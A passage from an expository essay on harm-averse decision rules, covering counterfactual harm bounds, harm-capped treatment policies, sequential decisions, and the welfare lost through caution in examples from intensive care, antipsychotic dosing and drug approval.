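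This reasoning gives the same limits as a formula that Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published in 2000, which Pearl later developed with Ang Li and Scott Mueller. Maringgele (2025), in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, counts Tian and Pearl's bounds among the classical methods. The bounds require the trial and the records to describe the same population, and a treatment to work equally well whether a patient chose it or was assigned to it. Patients do not have to choose at random, and if they did, the records would add nothing, because those who took the treatment would be no different from those who declined.

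In Mueller and Pearl's example of men and women, described earlier, the combined data even fixed the harm exactly, at 21% for the men. In their invented figures, 70% of the men take the drug when free to choose, and 70% recover both among those who take it and among those who don't. The men who choose the drug and recover are therefore 49% of all the men (0.7 × 0.7). Since 49% is also the share who recover when all the men are treated, none of those who decline the drug would recover on it. By the same arithmetic, none of the men who choose it would recover without it.

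A doctor with λ = 2 would still refuse to treat all the men. But she could ask each man what he would choose and treat those who want the drug. Then 70% would recover, compared with 49% if she treated everyone, and she would harm nobody. This result depends on the men knowing exactly what is good for them, which few real patients can, and on their continuing to choose as they did before she started asking.

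### Spending a harm budget where it buys most

Knowing patients' characteristics also helps a hospital that limits harm. Suppose it caps worst-case harm at 5% of all patients. If it cannot tell mild from severe cases, it can treat a quarter of its patients, chosen at random, and 57.5% survive. If it can tell them apart, it treats all the severe cases, which also reaches the cap, and 77.5% survive.

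In *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used limits of this kind as a criterion for learning treatment policies from data. They classify patients by their outcomes with and without treatment, which is called principal stratification. Nobody can observe which class a patient belongs to, so they use an upper bound on harm.

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, work out the best policy under such a cap. The policy is to rank patients by the ratio of their gain to their worst-case harm and treat them, highest first, until the cap is reached, skipping anyone whom treatment does not help on average. In the example, the ratio is 5.5 for severe cases and 1 for mild ones, so severe cases are treated first.

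In practice a hospital has to estimate these ratios and may get them wrong. Jin and Egami protect the cap against such errors by testing, for each new patient, the hypothesis that treatment would harm her. A trial participant who did badly on the treatment may have been harmed by it, and one who did well without it might have been harmed if treated. For each type of patient, their method counts whichever of these two groups gives the tighter limit. The hospital treats the new patient if a small enough share of the participants checked are both counted as possibly harmed and have ratios at least as good as hers.

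In a randomised trial with yes-or-no outcomes, the probability of treating and harming a new patient from the same population then stays below the cap, however many participants the trial has. Poor estimates may lead the policy to treat the wrong people and lose some of the benefit, but the guarantee still holds. However, the method still assumes the worst about everything the trial doesn't determine.

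If current practice gives different patients different treatments, the default also varies between patients. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* gives conditions under which the best change to current practice involves ranking groups by their characteristics and current treatment. Under those conditions, any group that switches moves directly to the treatment that is best for it.

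### When the default is an unaided expert

In some settings, a plausible assumption makes the harm measurable without making it zero. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study systems that help an expert classify something, such as a picture, by restricting her to a shortened list of possible answers. The default is to let her work alone, and the system does harm when she gets the answer wrong with the list but would have got it right without it.

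They assume that an expert who would find the right answer on a list would also find it on any shorter list drawn from the first that still includes it. Shortening the list can then hurt her only by removing the right answer. The harm is therefore the share of cases in which she is right on her own and the list omits the answer. The designer can calculate this from her unaided answers before anyone uses the system.

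No experiment can verify this assumption, because it compares two answers that the same expert would give to the same case under different conditions. Straitouri and colleagues also consider a weaker version that experiments can check, in which experts succeed at least as *often* with the shorter list when the right answer is on it. But success rates do not show who succeeds, so the harm is again uncertain. It may include up to as many further cases as there were cases in which the expert, working alone, was wrong although the answer was on the list. The resulting range was often wide.

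They tested the method under the stronger assumption on a dataset of 32,431 classifications of noisy pictures by 145 people, leaving out the noisiest pictures because people did poorly on them. Each picture had 16 possible answers. On one set of the remaining pictures, unaided people were right about 77% of the time, and the five classifiers used to shorten the lists were right between 69% and 85% of the time. The caps on harm were 1% and 5%. Every system that removed any answers did some harm, and the 1% cap ruled out the most accurate version of each system. A second dataset, with 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had used shortened lists, showed the same trade-off between accuracy and harm.

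With a cap of zero on harm, the designer would have to show the expert all 16 answers, which is the same as leaving her alone. More information would not end this refusal to help, because even if the stronger assumption is exactly right, and the harm is therefore known, a shortened list sometimes omits an answer that the expert would have found.

### Decisions made one after another

Uncertainty about counterfactuals grows over a sequence of decisions. In a *Markov decision process*, an agent repeatedly observes a state and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. An unknown counterfactual at one step can change the state the agent faces next, so wide limits at each step lead to even wider limits on the final result.

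In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) ask what would have happened if an agent had acted differently along a path already observed. Their limits on counterfactual probabilities account for every causal model that fits the data and their assumptions, and for errors in estimating probabilities from the data. Without further assumptions, these limits often run from 0 to 1.

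They therefore add two assumptions. The first is that a different outcome would have occurred under the other action only if that action made it more likely relative to the observed outcome. The second is that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the imagined world, or make a possible outcome that didn't happen more likely there.

In one test, an agent moves around a simulated grid, and the expected total reward of the policy in question is 333. The table gives the average limits on that reward over 100 observed paths:

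| Data used to estimate the probabilities | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated paths | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 simulated paths | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 simulated paths | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

More data narrow the range quickly at first, but an agent that knew every probability exactly would still have a range of 138 points, because it would not know the causal model.

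Choosing a single causal model removes the remaining uncertainty, and many researchers choose the Gumbel-max model. Lally and colleagues compared policies chosen this way with policies chosen for their worst case, scoring both by their worst case across all the causal models they allowed. On the grid, the Gumbel-max policies averaged 227 and the worst-case policies 283. In a second environment, Frozen Lake, the averages were about −5 and 35. Picking one model can therefore end a refusal but lead to worse choices if the model is wrong.

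Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also study sequences of decisions but subtract a penalty for the share of people harmed at each step. To calculate that share, they assume a statistical form for the relationship between a person's outcomes under two actions, and a value for the correlation between those outcomes. The correlation cannot be estimated from data, so they recommend trying a range of plausible values.

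The clever trade in the earlier stock-market example, which adds $10 to an average return of $100, shows how much depends on that value. If returns follow a normal distribution, the correlation between the returns with and without the trade gives:

| Correlation | Chance that the trade lowers the return | Expected harm | Largest λ at which the assistant trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (worst case) | 48% | $75 | 0.13 |
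| 0 | 47% | $52 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 41% | $13 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 24% | $2 | 5 |
| 1 | 0% | $0 | no limit |

An assistant that gives harm double weight would still refuse the trade at a correlation of 0.9, which would usually be considered very strong. Only someone who knows how the trade works can justify a correlation of 1, and that person would not need to estimate the harm.

### Knowing how many and knowing who

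Learning exactly how many patients a treatment harms can end a refusal only if the number is small enough. As shown earlier, a hospital that knew that treatment 2 harms 10% of patients would still refuse it at λ = 4, and further evidence for that figure would only make the refusal firmer.

Learning *which* patients the treatment harms is more useful. Suppose somebody invents a blood test for the allergy, and a new trial reports results separately for patients who test positive and negative. Everyone without the allergy survives on treatment 2, so its worst-case harm for them is zero and the hospital gives it to them at any λ. The hospital does not give it to allergic patients, all of whom would die on it. The hospital needs no assumption about counterfactuals, because the trial results alone rule out harm to those who get the treatment.

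At λ = 2, the test also narrows the gap in overall survival between hospitals with different defaults from 30 percentage points to 6. A hospital whose default is no treatment still refuses to give treatment 1 to allergic patients, since it might kill 20% of them. Half of the allergic patients survive, and overall survival is 90%. If the default is either treatment 1 or treatment 2, the hospital gives allergic patients treatment 1, 80% of them survive, and overall survival is 96%.

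A second test, for resistance to treatment 1, brings all three hospitals to 96% at any λ. Allergic patients who are not resistant all survive on treatment 1, so every hospital can give it to them with no possibility of harm. Treatment 1 makes no difference to survival for patients who are both allergic and resistant.

These tests work because, in this model, fixed traits determine who survives. In the Russian roulette example, survival depends on a spin that has not yet happened, so no examination of the player could reveal whether the safer gun would kill her. If a drug's fatal reactions depend on luck in the same way, a doctor who weighs them heavily enough will keep refusing the drug, however much she learns about her patients.

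## How much welfare the caution gives up

When a rule blocks a treatment that works on average, patients lose the benefit they would have had. *Forgone welfare* is the expected benefit lost when a rule keeps the default even though an alternative has higher expected utility.

Forgone welfare in a hospital is an average over all patients. Each patient for whom the rule keeps the default counts as the amount by which patients of that type would have done better, on average, with the best alternative. Patients who get the alternative count as zero, and so do patients for whom the default is best.

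If survival is all that matters, the welfare lost by withholding a treatment from a given type of patient is the survival gain it would have brought. Under a harm penalty, the rule withholds the treatment only if that gain is below λ times the treatment's worst-case harm, so the loss from withholding it is below that amount too.

For treatments 1 and 2, the gain is 0.30 and the worst-case harm is 0.2. A hospital whose default is no treatment refuses both when λ is above 1.5, so it forgoes 0.30 in welfare per patient, which means 300 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. At λ = 2 the bound is 0.4, which is reasonably close to the actual loss of 0.30. At λ = 10 the bound is 2, which is useless because a treatment can save at most one life per patient.

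The limits on survival rates give a better bound at high values of λ. Let W be the worst-case harm. At least a share W must survive under the default and at least a share W must die under the treatment, so the gain cannot exceed 1 − 2W. A refused gain is also below λW. The two limits meet at W = 1/(λ + 2), and the largest possible loss is therefore just under λ/(λ + 2):

| λ | Largest possible loss per patient | Treatment that comes closest to it |
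|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | Raises survival from 33% to 67% |
| 2 | 0.50 | Raises survival from 25% to 75% |
| 10 | 0.83 | Raises survival from 8% to 92% |
| 100 | 0.98 | Raises survival from 1% to 99% |

Forgone welfare depends only on survival rates, so a trial can measure it. The harm that the hospital avoids by refusing is uncertain. In the example, refusing costs 300 lives per 1,000 whichever causal model is true, and it spares somewhere between 0 and 200 patients from being killed by the treatment. (The 300 already allows for those deaths. If the treatment kills 200, it saves 500.)

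The loss also depends on the default and on what the hospital knows about its patients. It is zero if the default is either treatment, because 80% then survive. In the earlier example with mild and severe cases, a hospital with λ = 2 that could tell them apart refused to treat only the mild cases. These patients were half of the total and would have gained 5 points from treatment, so the hospital gave up 0.025 in welfare, compared with 0.30 when it could not tell the cases apart.

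### Catheters in intensive care

Ben-Michael and colleagues used data on 5,735 intensive-care patients to estimate how much caution reduces welfare. Of these patients, 2,184 had right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which a doctor passes a catheter into the pulmonary artery. The procedure can lead to life-saving treatment, but a controversial 1996 study by Connors and colleagues found that it raised mortality on average.

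Doctors had chosen which patients received a catheter, so Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for 66 recorded characteristics, most of them clinical. They estimated that the catheter raised mortality within 30 days by 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. They then looked for policies under which only some patients would receive a catheter.

They fixed the weight on saving a patient at 1 and varied the weight on causing a death from 0.5 to 2. When that second weight was above 1, they judged policies by their worst-case loss compared with never using the catheter. A weight of 2 corresponds to λ = 1 with no catheter as the default. When the weight was below 1, they compared policies with always using the catheter. A weight of 0.5 makes failing to save a patient twice as bad as causing a death, which corresponds to λ = 1 with the catheter as the default.

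The simplest policies used two variables: a patient's estimated chance of surviving two months, and whether the patient had a do-not-resuscitate order. Doctors would use the catheter if the chance of survival was below a threshold, which could depend on whether the patient had an order. With equal weights, the best policy was to catheterise patients without an order whose chance was below 50%, and nobody with an order. As the weight on causing a death rose, the threshold fell until no patient received a catheter. As the weight fell, the policy expanded to catheterise almost all patients without an order and most of those with one, even though the catheter appeared to raise mortality among many of them.

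Treating nobody gave up a benefit, since the catheter seemed to help patients without an order whose chance of survival was below 50%. It also seemed to help those whose chance was above 80%, but they did not get it even with equal weights. A policy with a single threshold could not treat them without also treating everybody in between, so caution did not cause that loss.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also fitted small decision trees using ten clinical variables. For each tree, they calculated the largest share of patients who might miss a catheter that would have saved them, and the largest share who might die because of a catheter.

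| Policy | Could miss a useful catheter | Could be harmed by a catheter | Expected mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catheter for almost nobody | Up to 25% | Almost none | In between |
| Equal weights on harm and benefit | Just over 18% | Up to 6% | Lowest |
| Catheter for almost everybody | Almost none | Up to 30% | Highest |

The 25% in the first row is an upper bound on the share of patients who would die for want of a catheter. It assumes that the catheter saves the largest share of patients consistent with the data. In that case, it also kills the largest share consistent with the data, about 30%. At the other extreme, it might save hardly anybody.

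Although each bound is uncertain, the gap between them is not. The number of patients whom a treatment saves minus the number it kills is its effect on survival, so subtracting one upper bound from the other gives that effect. Moving from the equal-weights policy to almost no catheters raises the possible missed benefit by about 7 points and removes up to 6 points of possible harm. Mortality therefore rises by roughly 1 point. Moving from equal weights to almost universal use adds up to 24 points of harm and removes up to 18 points of missed benefit, so mortality rises by roughly 6 points. (The difference between 6 and 1 agrees with the estimated average effect of 4.5 points, allowing for rounding.)

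Extreme caution about using the catheter led to the loss of about one life in a hundred, while extreme caution about withholding it led to the loss of about six. This is because the catheter was harmful on average, which made "no catheter" a good default. In the three-option example, the default was bad and the loss was 30 lives in a hundred. A hospital cannot tell from λ alone how many lives a worst-case rule will lose.

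Even the figure of one in a hundred is uncertain, because it comes from rounded percentages and is smaller than the standard error of the average effect. It also depends on the recorded characteristics accounting for the difference between patients who received catheters and those who did not. If doctors tended to use catheters on patients who looked sicker in ways that nobody recorded, the procedure is safer than it appears and refusing it gives up more welfare. The worst-case bounds do not cover this possibility, because they allow for ignorance about counterfactuals but treat the estimated survival rates as correct.

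### A lower dose of aripiprazole

Caution seems to give up very little welfare in a study by Richens and colleagues of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Their model of how symptoms respond to the daily dose comes from a meta-analysis of randomised trials in patients with schizoaffective disorder. Utility is the improvement in a patient's symptom score and the default is a dose of zero, so the drug harms a patient if her symptoms would have improved more without it. Side effects count only if they affect the score.

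The dose with the largest average improvement is 19.3 mg a day. At λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. A patient can halve the expected harm by giving up 0.2% of the improvement, or reduce it by 90% by giving up 2%.

The trade is so favourable because the average improvement levels off near the best dose while the expected harm is still rising steeply, so a slightly smaller dose reduces the harm and loses almost no benefit. The expected harm is also very small. With the model's published parameters, 19.3 mg improves symptoms by about 10.4 points on average and has an expected harm of about 0.005 points, which even a weight of 100 raises to only about 0.5 points.

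But this result does not show that *worst-case* caution gives up little welfare, because Richens and colleagues assumed that they knew the causal model. In their model, part of each patient's score is random noise that would be the same at any dose, an assumption that a trial cannot confirm. The noise cancels when they compare a patient's scores with and without the drug, so it adds nothing to the harm.

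The assumption makes a great difference. Suppose the shared noise has a standard deviation of 10 points. A doctor who knows only the distribution of scores at each dose has to allow for a model in which the patients who would do best without the drug do worst on it. The worst-case harm of the 19.3 mg dose is then about 4.1 points instead of 0.005. Once λ is a little over 2.5, the worst-case rule excludes every dose. At λ = 10, a doctor who knew the model would lower the dose by less than 1 mg, but one who followed the worst-case rule would prescribe nothing and give up the whole improvement.

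Another reason to be careful with the 90% figure is that the model's random effects come from a meta-analysis, where such effects usually describe differences between trials. Richens and colleagues use them to describe differences between patients' responses. If patients vary more than trials do, which seems likely, the true harm at every dose is larger than the model implies.

### Approving and rejecting drugs

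A drug regulator faces a similar choice between two errors, approving a drug that does not work (a Type I error) and rejecting one that does (a Type II error). By convention, trials limit the chance of the first error to 2.5% and enrol enough patients to have about an 80% chance of detecting an effective drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015) that a regulator could avoid Type I errors completely by rejecting every drug. Rejecting every drug resembles always taking the default action, which causes zero harm.

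Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in the published version of that paper, ask what the threshold should be if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to minimise the expected harm to patients' health from both errors. They estimate that harm from a national study of the burden of disease in 2010. As the 2015 version describes it, the method assigns prior probabilities to two hypotheses, that the drug is ineffective and has side effects or that it has a particular beneficial effect. It then chooses the number of patients in the trial and the approval threshold together, taking into account both the patients in the trial and those the decision affects afterwards.

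For pancreatic cancer, the best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug was 23.9% to 27.8%, roughly ten times the conventional 2.5%. For prostate cancer, it was only 1.2% to 1.5%. The earlier version gave 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for hypertensive heart disease. A patient who will soon die without treatment loses little by trying a drug that doesn't work, but may lose a great deal if the regulator rejects one that does.

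If 50 of 100 drugs for pancreatic cancer work, and all 100 go through trials of the conventional size, a regulator using a threshold of 2.5% would approve about 1 of the 50 useless drugs and reject 10 of the 50 effective ones. At 27.9%, the threshold in the 2015 version, it would approve about 14 useless drugs and reject fewer than 1 effective drug. Whether 9 additional effective drugs are worth 13 additional useless ones depends on how good the effective drugs are and how dangerous the useless ones are.

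FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from an American free-market organisation, cites the working paper as support for the view that the FDA is far too conservative. It argues that regulators have an incentive to be cautious because the victims of a bad drug appear in newspapers, while people who die for lack of a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". This plausibly explains why a regulator might ignore forgone welfare. But the prostate cancer result conflicts with the claim that the FDA is too conservative, because the conventional threshold there is too lenient.

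One weakness of the calculation is that its answers depend on the prior probabilities and on how heavily each error is weighted. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that a dying patient and a company facing lawsuits would weight the errors differently. Another weakness is that it treats the set of drugs tested as fixed, when a lenient threshold makes it more profitable for companies to test doubtful ones. Suppose a trial costs $20 million and approval is worth $200 million. Testing a useless drug would lose money on average if its chance of approval were 2.5%, but make money if it were 27.9%. The share of useless drugs among those tested would then rise, so the best threshold would be stricter than the calculation suggests.

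Regulators still give the first error priority. The FDA's guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine trial data with earlier information, proposes calibrating a trial to its Type I error rate as the first approach to design, according to *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog. To find out how much priority the conventional threshold implies, Montazerhodjat and Lo reverse their calculation and ask how bad each error would have to be, relative to the other, for that threshold to be the best one.

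Drug approval is a useful comparison for a worst-case harm rule because both protect the status quo by giving one kind of mistake more weight. But a larger trial can make both of the regulator's errors rarer without narrowing the harm bounds. If survival rose from 50% to 80% in a trial with 100 patients in each group, the drug would easily pass the FDA's conventional test, yet the worst-case rule at λ = 2 would reject it. Isakov and colleagues also minimise an average loss using prior probabilities, which a worst-case rule is designed to avoid.

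The two kinds of caution can do their damage in different diseases. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that about 1% of patients with the most advanced stage of pancreatic cancer survive for five years. If five-year survival is the outcome, a new drug can kill at most the 1% of patients who would otherwise have survived. By the bound above, a worst-case rule with λ = 2 can give up at most 2 percentage points of survival for these patients. The rule would therefore do little damage in pancreatic cancer, where Isakov and colleagues find the conventional threshold much too strict.

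### Whether forgone welfare is a cost

Defenders of the harm penalty can object to the calculation of forgone welfare because it counts one patient saved as making up for one patient killed, which anyone who chooses a positive λ rejects. Equal weights gave the lowest mortality in the catheter study, but these defenders would expect that result, since a policy with equal weights aims to minimize mortality.

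This reply is sound but limited. If a doctor with λ = 2 knows that a treatment saves 50% of patients and kills 20%, and she refuses it, she gives up 30 percentage points of survival because of a principle she holds.

But she can also measure the loss by her own standard, by subtracting λ times the harm that the treatment would actually have done. For a refusal at λ = 2, the results are:

| Share of patients the treatment would kill | Forgone welfare | Loss by the doctor's own standard |
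|---|---|---|
| 0% (treatment 1) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% (treatment 2) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 20% (worst case) | 0.30 | −0.10 |

In the last row the loss is negative, so she was right to refuse. In the first row nobody would have been harmed, so her aversion to harm does not reduce the loss at all. A worst-case rule accepts losses like the one in the first row to avoid the outcome in the last, and the defender's reply about exchange rates does not justify this. The defender also needs the premise, discussed earlier, that a doctor must be able to guarantee an acceptable ratio of benefit to harm.
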